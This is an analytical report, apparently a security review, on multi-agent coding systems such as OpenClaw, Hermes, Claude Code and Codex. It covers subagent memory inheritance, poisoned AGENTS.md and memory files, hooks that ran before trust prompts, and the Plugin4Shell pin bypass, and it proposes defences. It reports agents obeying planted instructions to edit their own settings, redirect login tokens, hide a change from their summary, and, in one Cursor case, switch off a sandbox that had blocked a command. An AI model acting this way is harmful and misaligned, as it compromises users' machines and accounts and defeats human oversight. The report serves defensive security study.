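- MiniMax M2.5
- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick
- Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus
- DeepSeek-V3.2
- OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex

All five reproduced the failures. Cai and colleagues infer that the framework is at fault and that changing the model brings no meaningful improvement. This is convincing for the copied memory and the tool list, which the framework assembles before the model does anything. It is less convincing for the other steps, because a model chose to run the program and to end the other child. The model evidently made some difference, since the researchers disguised the program to get past a vendor's safeguards.

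For Hermes and Agent Zero they compared designs and did not repeat the full set of demonstrations.

| Failure | OpenClaw | Hermes | Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory inheritance | Demonstrated | No; the child starts from a prompt written for its role | No, for the same reason |
| Missing tool restrictions | Demonstrated | Yes, but harder to exploit; some commands need the user's confirmation | Yes, but harder to exploit |
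| Stale copies | Demonstrated with a shared file | Yes | Yes |
| One child ending another | Demonstrated | Does not arise; no session-based children | Does not arise, for the same reason |

Cai and colleagues attribute the better results of Hermes and Agent Zero largely to missing features rather than deliberate security design. This seems too harsh on Hermes. *Delegate Tool* (2026), the source file that starts Hermes children, gave each child a fresh conversation in the March 2026 release and always removed certain tools. Nous Research, which develops Hermes, has since documented that a child inherits its parent's enabled toolsets and that the parent's model cannot request others for it. The stated purpose is to prevent delegated work from gaining capabilities the parent lacks, a restriction known as attenuation. The child also loses the tools for saving memory and sending messages.

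Attenuation can still leave a child with tools its task doesn't need. A Hermes child that only has to summarise a web page still has the terminal if its parent has it. The same applies to coding agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports 45 runs of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering nine combinations of product and permission mode. In every run, a child could write outside the working folder if and only if its parent could.

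A Hermes child starts with a "fresh conversation" but can still inherit project files. According to Nous Research, if the parent has a working folder, every child's system prompt includes that folder's project context files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. An attacker who can write to one of those files can therefore insert text into the child's system prompt, even if the parent chooses the task text carefully.

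### How much an OpenClaw child really copies

Cai and colleagues describe OpenClaw's copying in two conflicting ways. They write that starting a child gives it two instruction files, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, along with the parent's stored credentials as a fallback. In the same sentence, they claim that the child in practice receives the parent's complete state, including the chat history. The two descriptions imply very different attack surfaces.

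An early version of OpenClaw's documentation supports the narrower account. It lists those two files and explicitly excludes several others, including those that describe the agent's personality and its user. By late May, the documentation listed five files and still excluded MEMORY.md, the agent's main notes file. It also stated that a child starts isolated unless the caller asks for a fork.

The exception is a child tied to a Discord thread, where the user can keep talking to it. This child starts as a fork by default. Thread sessions already copied conversations before the tested release. OpenClaw's *fix(session): prevent silent overflow on parent thread forks* describes a new thread session as inheriting the parent's transcript unless the parent has grown past 100,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes. OpenClaw's *Session Management Deep Dive* (2026) dates that change to 25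 February. The researchers used Discord and session-based children, so thread forks probably explain what the paper reports.

The claim of complete copying therefore seems right for thread-bound children and wrong for ordinary ones. It also isn't clear that the copying broke the memory invariant, because a fork is `inherit-full` by design and the invariant allows an `inherit-full` child to have everything. A user who asks for a joke-teller in a thread presumably doesn't want it to have the parent's standing orders, but she never chose a mode. The fault is a default that she may not know about. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, the caller can prevent the copy by setting `context: "isolated"`.

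OpenClaw also starts the child with an isolated context automatically when the parent's conversation is too large. The same request in the same thread can therefore produce a child with all of the parent's history at first, and a child with none of it once the conversation has grown too long. By October, the result of the start call showed which kind of child the caller got.

An isolated child still gets the instruction files and can use stored credentials. OpenClaw's spring documentation said that it did not yet support fully isolated credentials for each agent. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, published by OpenClaw in the autumn, says that no setting separates an agent's credentials from the shared ones. Forking can also expose secrets, because the copied conversation contains the output of earlier tool calls. According to OpenClaw, forked children running on Codex receive that output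 with any secrets unmasked.

OpenClaw's tool limits have become stricter since the study. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* denies children a fixed group of tools, including those for scheduling jobs and messaging other sessions, and ordinary settings cannot restore them. An operator can also give children a list of permitted tools, which is applied as a final filter. The fixed group does not include the command line, so a child can still have it unless the operator's settings remove it. The built-in denials do not apply to children that the user opens as visible sessions in the dashboard, but inherited and configured restrictions still do.

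The policy includes one deliberate exception to attenuation. An operator can let an agent that cannot run commands delegate work to a named coding agent that can. This suits an agent that reads messages from strangers and should not have a command line, but an injected message could then cause that agent to delegate a harmful task. OpenClaw lets only the operator grant this exception, and the model cannot request it when starting a child. Restrictions from other layers, such as the sandbox or the sender's identity, still apply.

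### Contamination in a tree of seven agents

Suppose a root agent R starts two children, A and B. A starts A1 and A2, and B starts B1 and B2, so R has six descendants. An attacker gets a sentence (ε in the model) into R's memory before R starts either child.

Under full copying, m(A) = m(R) and m(B) = m(R), so both children have the sentence. Each grandchild copies its parent, so one injection reaches all seven agents. The same is true for a tree of any depth, since each copy contains everything in the previous one.

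A child copies its parent's memory once, when it starts, so timing matters. If the sentence reaches R after A has started but before B has, B copies it, but A has a clean copy and so will A1 and A2, whenever they start. If the sentence enters at A, copying can spread it only to A's descendants.

| Where the sentence enters | Agents holding it under full copying | Agents holding it if nobody puts it in a task prompt |
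|---|---|---|
| R, before any child starts | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| R, after A has started and before B | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| A, before A1 and A2 start | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The last column shows the benefit of a narrow task prompt. Each child receives only what its parent writes for it, so the sentence spreads only if a parent includes it. If a parent that holds the sentence includes it with probability p, independently for each child, then each of R's two children holds it with probability p and each of the four grandchildren with probability p². The expected number of contaminated descendants is 2p + 4p², which is 0.24 at p = 0.1, 2 at p = 0.5, and 6 at p = 1, the same as full copying.

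Nobody has measured p, but there is reason to think it isn't small once a parent has obeyed the injected sentence. That parent writes the children's task prompts, and the sentence may include an instruction to pass it on. Narrow prompts work well against injected text that the parent has read but not obeyed, and much less well once the parent has obeyed it. They also don't help if every child loads the same poisoned file, as Hermes and OpenClaw children can.

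The model describes what text reaches an agent, not whether the agent obeys it. How many of the seven would act on the sentence depends on the language model and on what each agent is doing at the time.

Trees can be much larger than this one. According to its early documentation, OpenClaw allowed one level of children by default, with at most five active at a time. By autumn, it allowed five levels with five active children per agent, which permits 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants. In practice, other limits would stop most users far short of that, and ordinary children would start isolated, but an unnoticed fork near the root can now do more harm than before.

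### Cleaning the parent does not clean the child

If the user deletes the sentence from R's conversation while A is still working, A can go on acting on it, because the program doesn't read R's conversation again. It keeps sending A's model the context it built when A started, plus whatever A has done since. In the study's notation, if A started at time t₀, then m(A) still comes from m(R) at t₀, however much R changes later.

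A narrower prompt makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. If the small part that R selected contains the sentence, the sentence is as permanent there as in a full copy. Because of the delay, A also never sees a safety rule that the user gives R after A has started.

The user therefore has to stop A and any child it has started, and treat their output as suspect. Otherwise A may finish, report to R, and put the deleted sentence back into R's context. The user also needs to check the files A has written, for the same reason.

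OpenClaw has automated part of this. When a user resets a whole conversation, OpenClaw first cancels its unfinished children. If it cannot cancel them all, it reports a failure and leaves the conversation as it was. A reset also cuts off any surviving child's access to memory it inherited from the parent, starting with the child's next protected operation. These measures are useful, but they respond to a full reset, so telling the parent to ignore an earlier message doesn't trigger them.

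Stopping an agent may not stop everything it started. In the tests in *Ring-0 by Default*, Claude Code's tool for stopping background tasks reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. A user relying on that list would think the cleanup was complete.

### Three defences and what they assume

Cai and colleagues propose a registry for tools and termination, a filter for inherited memory, and a log for text that someone later withdraws. They explain how each would have stopped their demonstration but do not report testing a working version.

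When a child starts, the Agent Capability Registry records what it may do. The parent registers the role ρ(b) of child b, and the registry derives the child's permitted tools, φ(b) = τ(ρ(b)), from that role. Nobody can change the entry afterwards. The program intercepts each call and permits it only if the requested tool is in φ(b). A parent also can't register any capability it doesn't hold itself, which adds the attenuation that the resource invariant lacks. If the registry had been in place, the child that ran the disguised program would not have had a command line.

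This is close to a sealed set, because the list is fixed at the start and the program enforces it. Cai and colleagues state as a theorem that a child under the registry can never use a tool outside its role. They give no proof, but the theorem nearly follows from the definition of the registry. It leaves the difficult parts as assumptions:

- Somebody has written a role map that gives each role only what it needs.
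- The parent chooses the right role, even if an attacker is influencing the parent.
- Every action passes through the check.

The last assumption fails if a role includes the command line, because the registry checks the request to run a command but not what the command does, which a sandbox has to limit. The registry also lists tools by name, so it doesn't detect changes to the code behind a permitted name.

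The registry lets only an agent's parent terminate that agent. Cai and colleagues first say that any other attempt is denied, but later describe a different design, in which the attempt is suspended until the shared parent approves it. Asking the parent for approval adds little protection if an injected sentence has already reached the parent.

The second defence divides the parent's memory into labelled segments. Labels run from public through task-local to privileged, and a child receives a segment only if its role is cleared for that label. In the joke-teller example, the child doesn't receive the keyword rule because the rule is task-local and the child's role isn't cleared for that label.

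Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the filter depends on correct labels and leave labelling to future work. The labels rank segments by sensitivity, which helps keep secrets but doesn't help block injected text. Injected text usually comes from a public source, such as a web page, so it would be correctly labelled as public and passed to every child in the tree. To stop it, each segment would need a second label recording who wrote the text and whether the user trusts the writer.

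A model is not a good choice for applying such labels. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists source attribution among the things that models do unreliably when one context contains text from several places. The program could label each piece of text as it arrives, according to whether the text came from the user or from a web request. But when a long conversation is summarised in a few sentences, each sentence may have several sources. It would be safest to give the summary the least trusted label of anything that went into it, but after a while nearly everything would carry that label.

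The third defence is an append-only log shared by the parent and its children. When the parent withdraws a segment, the program adds a revocation to the log. Before using an inherited segment, a child checks the log for a revocation of that segment made after the child started. If there is one, the segment is no longer valid for that child, and nobody has to rebuild the child's whole memory.

As written, the check looks only for revocations. Cai and colleagues describe a repair for the shared-file demonstration that relies on an update entry, which this check would miss, so the formula needs to cover updates too. They also concede that a model may not respond correctly when it finds something out of date. Their stronger version puts the check in the part of the program that commits an action and rejects any action based on an outdated segment.

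Even that version needs somebody to detect the bad text before it does harm, and it has to track which actions a segment has influenced. If the child has read the sentence and written "the user wants weekly exports" in its own notes, the note has a new identity, and revoking the sentence doesn't revoke the note. The program can leave the original sentence out of the next model call, but it can't easily find every conclusion the child drew from it. For a child that has been running for a while, starting again from clean inputs is more reliable than revoking parts of its memory.

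### Memory that lasts into the next session

Starting fresh helps only if the inputs are clean. After one successful attack, persistent memory can carry injected text into much later sessions, with no sign of its origin.

Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which text gets into an agent's long-term memory. The text may include an explicit instruction to save something. The agent may have standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant, which leaves the choice to the model. The program may summarise a long conversation and store the summary. The agent may also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, as Hermes does when it writes its own skills. Hermes also revises those skills after using them and treats any step that ran without error as a good one, so an injected step can become better established with each use.

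The study tested six kinds of attack on OpenClaw and Hermes. The simulated attacker controlled only outside material, such as web pages and emails, and knew neither the model nor the contents of memory. On average, the attacks wrote the intended content to memory in 50.46% of cases and got it retrieved in 41.05%. Agents that saved and consulted memory more readily were easier to poison. Existing defences against prompt injection gave incomplete protection because they look for text that reads like a command, so they miss false statements about the user's preferences that are phrased as ordinary facts.

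*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Claude Code and OpenClaw, with the attack delivered as plain text, images or PDF files. The malicious rule entered persistent memory in 61.7% to 77.5% of attempts, depending on the agent and model. Its success rate in later sessions ranged from 30.8% to 92.5%. Because the second range reaches higher than the first, it presumably counts only cases where the rule was already in memory. If so, the chance of both steps succeeding would be between 19% and 72%. Plain text worked best on both agents.

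Whether a poisoned note leads to a successful attack depends heavily on the user's later request. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested assistants that retrieve stored notes when a request seems to call for them. Complete attacks aimed at the agent's actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was close to the attacker's goal, and in at most 5% when it was unrelated. Most of the difference came from retrieval, since the assistants fetched the poisoned note for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Saving the note was not much of an obstacle. In the same study, the target note was saved in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested as their developers offered them to users.

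A child with a narrow job gets some protection if the program fetches memories by topic, but not if it loads files in full. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes OpenClaw as loading all its persistent files at the start of a session and letting the agent update them. A poisoned line in one of those files is therefore present whatever the user asks.

According to OpenClaw's May documentation, children don't receive MEMORY.md, but they do receive AGENTS.md and USER.md, which describes the user. If an attacker gets a false preference into USER.md, it therefore reaches every new child, including isolated ones. Hermes prevents children from saving memories by removing their memory tool. Claude Code gives a child persistent notes only if the child's definition has a `memory` field.

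Dash and colleagues trace many of these attacks to programs that save the model's memory entries without checking them first. A program could hold new entries until the user approves them, record the source of each, and refuse entries that come from outside material. The simplest rule for a child is to let it read a reviewed copy of the notes it needs and write none. In OpenClaw, removing the memory tool doesn't enforce this rule if the child keeps general file access, because the persistent notes are ordinary files in the agent's workspace.

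## Instruction files and hooks in project folders

Files in a project folder can also keep an attacker's text after a session ends. Besides instruction files, the folder may contain settings files, which can define hooks and start MCP servers. Most of this reaches child agents too.

Agent programs guard against this mainly with the trust prompt. The prompt does not help if the program acts on the folder's settings before the user answers, as Claude Code once did, or if the hostile file arrives after the user has trusted the folder, as happened with Codex and a Downloads folder.

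### Code that ran before the trust prompt

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In its clearest example, a developer copies a repository to her machine to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file defines a hook. Startup then went as follows:

1. The developer starts Claude Code in the folder.
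2. Claude Code reads the project's settings and finds the hook.
3. The hook's command runs under her account.
4. Claude Code asks whether she trusts the folder.

Answering "no" at the last step had no effect because the command had already run. Anthropic fixed this by changing Claude Code so that it doesn't read the project's settings until the developer accepts. If she declines, Claude Code never reads the hook. The other two flaws had the same cause and the same fix.

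The fix changes only the order of events. Claude Code still doesn't check whether a hook is safe, and it runs the hook if the developer accepts.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe an earlier case, which they reported for the security company Check Point in July 2025. A hook ran only after they chose "Yes, proceed", but Claude Code did not ask for permission again before running it, although the prompt had said that it might execute files "with your permission". Anthropic responded with a clearer warning. It concedes in its advisory, which the code host GitLab reproduces as *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), that the old wording did not properly explain what accepting would allow.

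Several researchers found that Claude Code did some things too early. The table includes more than the three cases Anthropic described, which Anthropic did not identify by advisory number.

| What Claude Code did before the user agreed | Fix or advisory |
|---|---|
| Started MCP servers that the project's own settings had approved | September 2025 |
| Checked the version of the package manager Yarn, which could run code named in the folder's Yarn settings | November 2025 |
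| Ran Git commands that obeyed Git settings in the folder | December 2025 |
| Ran hooks, and a script for fetching a key, from the project's settings | December 2025 |
| Sent requests containing the user's API key to an address in the project's settings | December 2025 |
| Took its permission mode from the project's settings and could skip the trust prompt as a result | March 2026 |

Donenfeld and Vanunu found the MCP flaw while testing the improved warning. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes the Yarn flaw.

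The Git commands show why Anthropic had to defer everything instead of blocking known dangers one at a time. A folder's Git settings can name programs for Git to run, and Claude Code ran `git status` before the prompt until version 2.0.34. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* then reported that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the prompt, one of which gave another way to run code. Version 2.0.71 fixed this, along with the hooks that ran before the prompt. Microsoft and JetBrains had already fixed similar faults in their code editors, so the problem is older than coding agents.

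The API key flaw could affect a whole team. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that someone with a stolen key could read and delete files in a workspace the victim shared with colleagues. Anthropic's fix blocks all network requests until the user accepts the prompt.

In the March 2026 case, the early step was deciding whether to show the prompt at all. According to *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in OSV, an open-source vulnerability database, Claude Code read its permission mode from the project's settings before making that decision. GitLab adds that a repository could set the mode to `bypassPermissions`, which made Claude Code skip the prompt without telling the user. Anthropic has fixed this flaw too, but it came to light after the period Anthropic's account covers and after the company had adopted deferral as the general fix.

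Attackers do use project settings. Google Cloud describes a fake coding test containing a file that a code editor reads when the user opens the folder, which leads to the download of hostile code. Security engines missed the file for several days after someone submitted it to the scanning service VirusTotal. Donenfeld and Vanunu suggest that people miss such files too because developers see configuration as information about a project and review it less strictly than code.

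### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Deferral protects a user who declines to trust a folder, but Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, reported an attack that works in folders the user already trusts. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates the disclosure, "Markdown Is the New Executable", to 22 October 2026.

Forever's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. Nobody knew how the file got there, but the researchers suspect a website, because common browsers let a page save a file to that folder without a click. Operating systems prompt users before running a downloaded program,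 but not for a text file.

According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. The user's earlier decision to trust the folder therefore also applies to an AGENTS.md file added later.

Weizman and Samet opened Codex in a folder containing the customer's file and gave it an arbitrary task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package named in the file before starting the task. Most tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. They think the file's length (13 kilobytes) and dull tone helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

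The researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code and found the agent much harder to fool. They succeeded when they used the file to instruct it to save a small settings change, presented as a company's internal gateway. The change would send Claude Code's requests, which include the user's login token, to the researchers' server. They replayed a captured token and took over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

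The reports disagree about what succeeded half the time. Help Net Security reports that Claude Code followed the redirection about 50% of the time. Mynavi News gives the same figure for processing remote code. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* says that Claude Code completed the whole chain in about half of the trials. Help Net Security's version seems more likely because it gives a separate, lower rate of about a fifth for running code within the same session.

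That lower rate depended on a child agent. The researchers' file also tried to make Claude Code start a helper agent, which connected through their server immediately. Without the helper, the server could take the model's place only when Claude Code next started in that folder. The helper presumably read the new setting when it started, while its parent was still using the old one. Help Net Security doesn't say whether the helper was an ordinary subagent or a second copy of Claude Code. Either way, the attacker could control the helper while its parent was still connected to Anthropic's model.

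The success rates are hard to apply to other users because Help Net Security gives neither the number of attempts nor the approval and sandbox settings. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Codex*, Codex by default has no network access and typically can't write outside the current workspace. Under those defaults, changing machine-wide settings and downloading a package should both have needed the user's approval, so the 90% figure may not apply to an installation with default settings.

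Forever's exposure data come from its own customers. About half of them run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code there. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could visit the page that saves the file and later follow the instructions in it. Forever sells monitoring for this kind of attack, but its figures are plausible because people often keep files they are about to work on in Downloads.

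### From a sentence to a setting

The planted file had a lasting effect on Codex because the agent could edit its own configuration. The file contained only text, which Codex loaded as standing instructions. The agent followed them and added an MCP server called "project tools" to Codex's machine-wide configuration file. Every later Codex session then ran the attacker's command, whichever folder the user opened.

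The attacker needed the model's cooperation only once, because Codex routinely starts the server once the entry exists. It does so even if the model would refuse a later instruction, or if a later session runs in another folder and never loads that AGENTS.md file. Deleting the file from Downloads doesn't remove the entry.

Child agents inherit the resulting setting, so a Codex child started weeks later in an unrelated project can have the attacker's tools. A careful definition of the child could withhold those tools, but the parent's session would still have run the command on the same machine. Leaving instruction files out of the child doesn't help either once the instruction has become a setting.

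The Claude Code attack changed the setting for the address where the program sends its requests. According to Clubic, Donenfeld and Vanunu had used the same setting to capture API keys. Anthropic's earlier fix kept Claude Code from using a project's address before the user accepted the trust prompt. In Forever's test, the agent itself wrote the address, in a folder where it was already allowed to work.

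Vendors could do more about this than Weizman and Samet suggest when they write that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch." Their reason is that an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. But ordinary work only requires an agent to follow a project's instructions, not to change the agent program's own configuration. A vendor could make the program, not the model, block any new server or request address until the user confirms it. Claude Code normally asks about such changes already.

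OpenAI took a similar view of a related finding. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a software library, built by NVIDIA's security testers, that wrote its own AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex. The file told the agent to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. The testers had switched off the agent's internet access, but that doesn't prevent this kind of attack because the instructions are already on the machine. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of using a compromised library. That is reasonable for the initial infection, since such a library can already run code, but the instruction file also lets the attacker influence what the agent tells the user.

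For now the repairs are mostly up to users. Weizman and Samet advise them to take these steps:

- never start an agent in the Downloads folder
- read any instruction file they didn't write before an agent does
- check the agent's settings for servers and addresses they didn't add
- keep approval prompts and sandboxes switched on
- replace the login token if they find a planted file

They also say that a computer where function-color was installed should count as compromised.

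### Why a child should keep some hooks

Organisations also use hooks to restrict agents, so removing every hook from a child agent can remove safeguards. Donenfeld and Vanunu list blocking changes to production files or sensitive folders among the common uses of hooks. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends a hook for Codex that blocks any edit to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or the files that configure the user's command line.

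Hooks are both useful as safeguards and dangerous because the model can't skip them. An injected sentence may cause a model to ignore a written rule against editing production files, but it can't override a hook that blocks those edits.

Suppose an organisation's hook blocks edits to its payment settings, and someone designs a child agent with no hooks. The parent can't edit those settings itself, but it can delegate the edit to the child. Removing the hooks has therefore given the child more authority than its parent, which breaks the rule of attenuation.

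Whether a child agent keeps a hook should depend on who can change it. The child should keep hooks that administrators control and lose those that arrive with a downloaded folder. Hooks in the user's own settings need individual review, since some enforce rules and others only format code. If a project hook performs a check the organisation relies on, an administrator can copy it into the managed settings, where project contributors can't alter it. In Claude Code, the user has to make this choice for the whole session, not for a single child.

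The agent also has to be unable to edit the hook and its script, or it could disable the protection. And the hook has to cover every way of making the change. Vaughan's example checks the tools that edit files, so it could miss a shell command that writes to the same file. His list also omits the configuration file that Codex changed in Forever's tests. He pairs the hook with a sandbox that limits where the agent can write, which would cover both gaps if the protected files are outside the permitted folders.

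### How much protection consent gives

Every fix so far relies at some point on a person answering a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's release.

Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even a careful user would approve most requests. The 93% figure therefore doesn't show that users approve harmful actions. Anthropic doesn't report the share of harmful requests that users refuse, which would be a more useful number.

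An experiment suggests that this share may be low when the danger is in ordinary-looking text. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a study in which 15 people each reviewed three README files and flagged anything unusual. None of them identified the malicious instructions. They commented only on grammar or wording in 40% of the reviews, and in three of the 45 reviews (6.6%) they suspected something inappropriate without identifying the attack. The sample was small, and the participants were judging documents, not approval prompts. But the result counts against the advice to read every unfamiliar instruction file, particularly one that looks like 13 kilobytes of engineering guidelines.

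To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, in which the operating system lets commands write inside the workspace and blocks the network by default. Claude Code can then run most commands without asking, which cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't say whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The sandbox helps even if they don't, because it also limits the actions that no longer need approval.

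The sandbox has two weaknesses in the cases described here. First, hostile instruction files and project settings are often inside the workspace, where the sandbox allows writing, so those files need separate protection. Second, in Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. According to Anthropic, a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get a command run outside the sandbox.

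*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a similar case in Cursor, which Forever saw during separate research on coding tools' built-in browsers. A web page contained a hidden command, which the user approved with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor has since patched the flaw.

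The trust prompt is weaker than a permission prompt in one respect, because the user answers it for a whole folder before the agent has proposed anything. Anthropic and Microsoft nevertheless cited it when they declined Forever's reports about their browsers. Weizman replied that the prompt gives no protection, because an agent is unusable in an untrusted project and so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He offers no measurements, but a developer who has downloaded a project to work on it has little reason to decline. The startup repairs help anyone who does decline. The Hacker News (2026) also reports a test that put the instructions in an ordinary README file, which triggered no trust prompt.

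Child agents make supervision harder. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the overall direction instead of each step. Anthropic expects this approach to work much less well with several agents. A user can follow one conversation as it happens, but she may see only a background child's summary.

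A program could make the trust prompt more useful by tying the user's answer to the contents of the folder's instruction and settings files. It would store a digest of each file and prompt the user again when one changed or a new one appeared. Codex would then have prompted the user about the AGENTS.md file in Downloads before loading it. This would add one more prompt, which many users would probably tolerate.

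## Plugins and skills that change after review

Marketplaces for coding-agent plugins already tie approval to the contents of a plugin's files. A reviewer approves one version, and the marketplace pins that version by recording its commit hash, a 40-character digest that Git computes from a snapshot of the files.

A hash protects users only if somebody reviewed the plugin and the agent program checks that the installed copy matches the hash. In 2026, security companies found hundreds of malicious skills on a marketplace that required no review, and four widely used coding agents turned out not to check the hash.

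### From the author to the child agent

Li and colleagues divide a skill's life into creation, distribution, deployment and execution. Plugins go through much the same stages, and background updates repeat some of them.

| Step | What happens | What anyone usually checks |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The author writes instructions and perhaps scripts | Nothing |
| Distribution | The author lists the package on a marketplace | Some marketplaces review one version and pin it; the major community marketplaces for skills require no security review |
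| Installation | The agent program fetches a copy and the user approves it | Whether the copy matches the pin, if there is a pin and the program verifies it |
| Update | The program fetches a newer version, often in the background | The same comparison, usually without asking the user again |
| Use | A parent or child agent loads the instructions and may run the scripts | Nothing about the content; the first approval still applies |

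Plugin marketplaces often approve code that is stored elsewhere and that someone else still controls. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes a marketplace as a catalogue file whose entries give the location of each plugin, often a Git repository.

Approving a skill also permits more than it appears to. Li and colleagues cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran working ransomware through a skill. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without another prompt.

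These checks finish before a child agent starts. Ordinary child agents in Claude Code can use installed skills by default. Withholding skills from a child doesn't stop a hook or local server in the same plugin from running in the parent's session.

### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR published a flaw that let a plugin's repository owner get around a pin. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* lists Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI as affected. Each program requested the pinned commit from Git but didn't check that it had received it. Because Git also looks up code by name, whoever controlled the repository could make the request return different code. The program then installed that code and reported that it had installed the pinned commit.

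The agent program did not compare the commit it downloaded with the pinned one. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that makes the program check which commit is in the folder after the download and stop if it differs from the pin. Gemini CLI fetched plugins through a different Git operation but also lacked this check. The fix has to be in the agent program because that program does the downloading. A marketplace can record the right hash but cannot make the program check it.

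An attacker first needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters lists three ways to get it: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository is transferred to a new owner. All three can happen even when the marketplace is honest and the user is careful.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the swap reaches an installed plugin when the marketplace moves its pin to a newer commit. The marketplace still has to accept a new version, but that is probably a small obstacle for someone who controls the repository and can submit a harmless update.

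Exploiting the flaw also depended on where the plugin was hosted. AIR acknowledges that the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot needs misleading names that GitHub rejects, though Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept them. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited this protection and the researchers replied that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts. A Copilot user whose plugins all come from GitHub was therefore at little risk from this flaw. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them use plugins from other hosts.

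AIR found the flaw in May and told the four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages in late September.

| Agent | Repair | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes includes the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
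| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no entry describing such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it is retiring the product and won't patch it |

According to Digital Matters, The Hacker News found that by 18 September none of the four vendors had published an advisory about the flaw and that it had no CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track known flaws. Users who rely on release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to install version 2.1.179 promptly.

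Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity was built without the pinning system that the attack relies on. That makes it immune to this attack, but users also can't rely on a pin to keep a plugin at its reviewed version.

### How many skills and agents

AIR supports its case with figures from two of its own earlier projects. In the first, it built and published a malicious skill, and says it took control of more than 26,000 agents. In the second, *SkillJacking*, it reports 925 skills in use whose maintainers no longer controlled the repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

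These totals are hard to interpret because AIR's summary of *SkillJacking* doesn't explain how the company identified hijacked skills or what it counted as an affected agent, which could be a download, an installation or a program in active use. The summary also doesn't make clear whether outsiders had taken over the repositories or AIR had done so to show it was possible. Help Net Security interprets the summary to mean that AIR found the skills already hijacked.

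Neither total is a count of Plugin4Shell victims. AIR had working demonstrations against all four agents, which shows that the flaw was real but not that anyone exploited it. The company also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, which it says the flaw did not affect, so it benefits if customers think the danger is large. The research matters mainly because it suggests that attackers can take control of repositories behind skills people already use, which is all Plugin4Shell requires.

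### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers uploaded skills that were malicious from the start to ClawHub, the community marketplace for OpenClaw skills, so they didn't need to get around a pin. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* says that any GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

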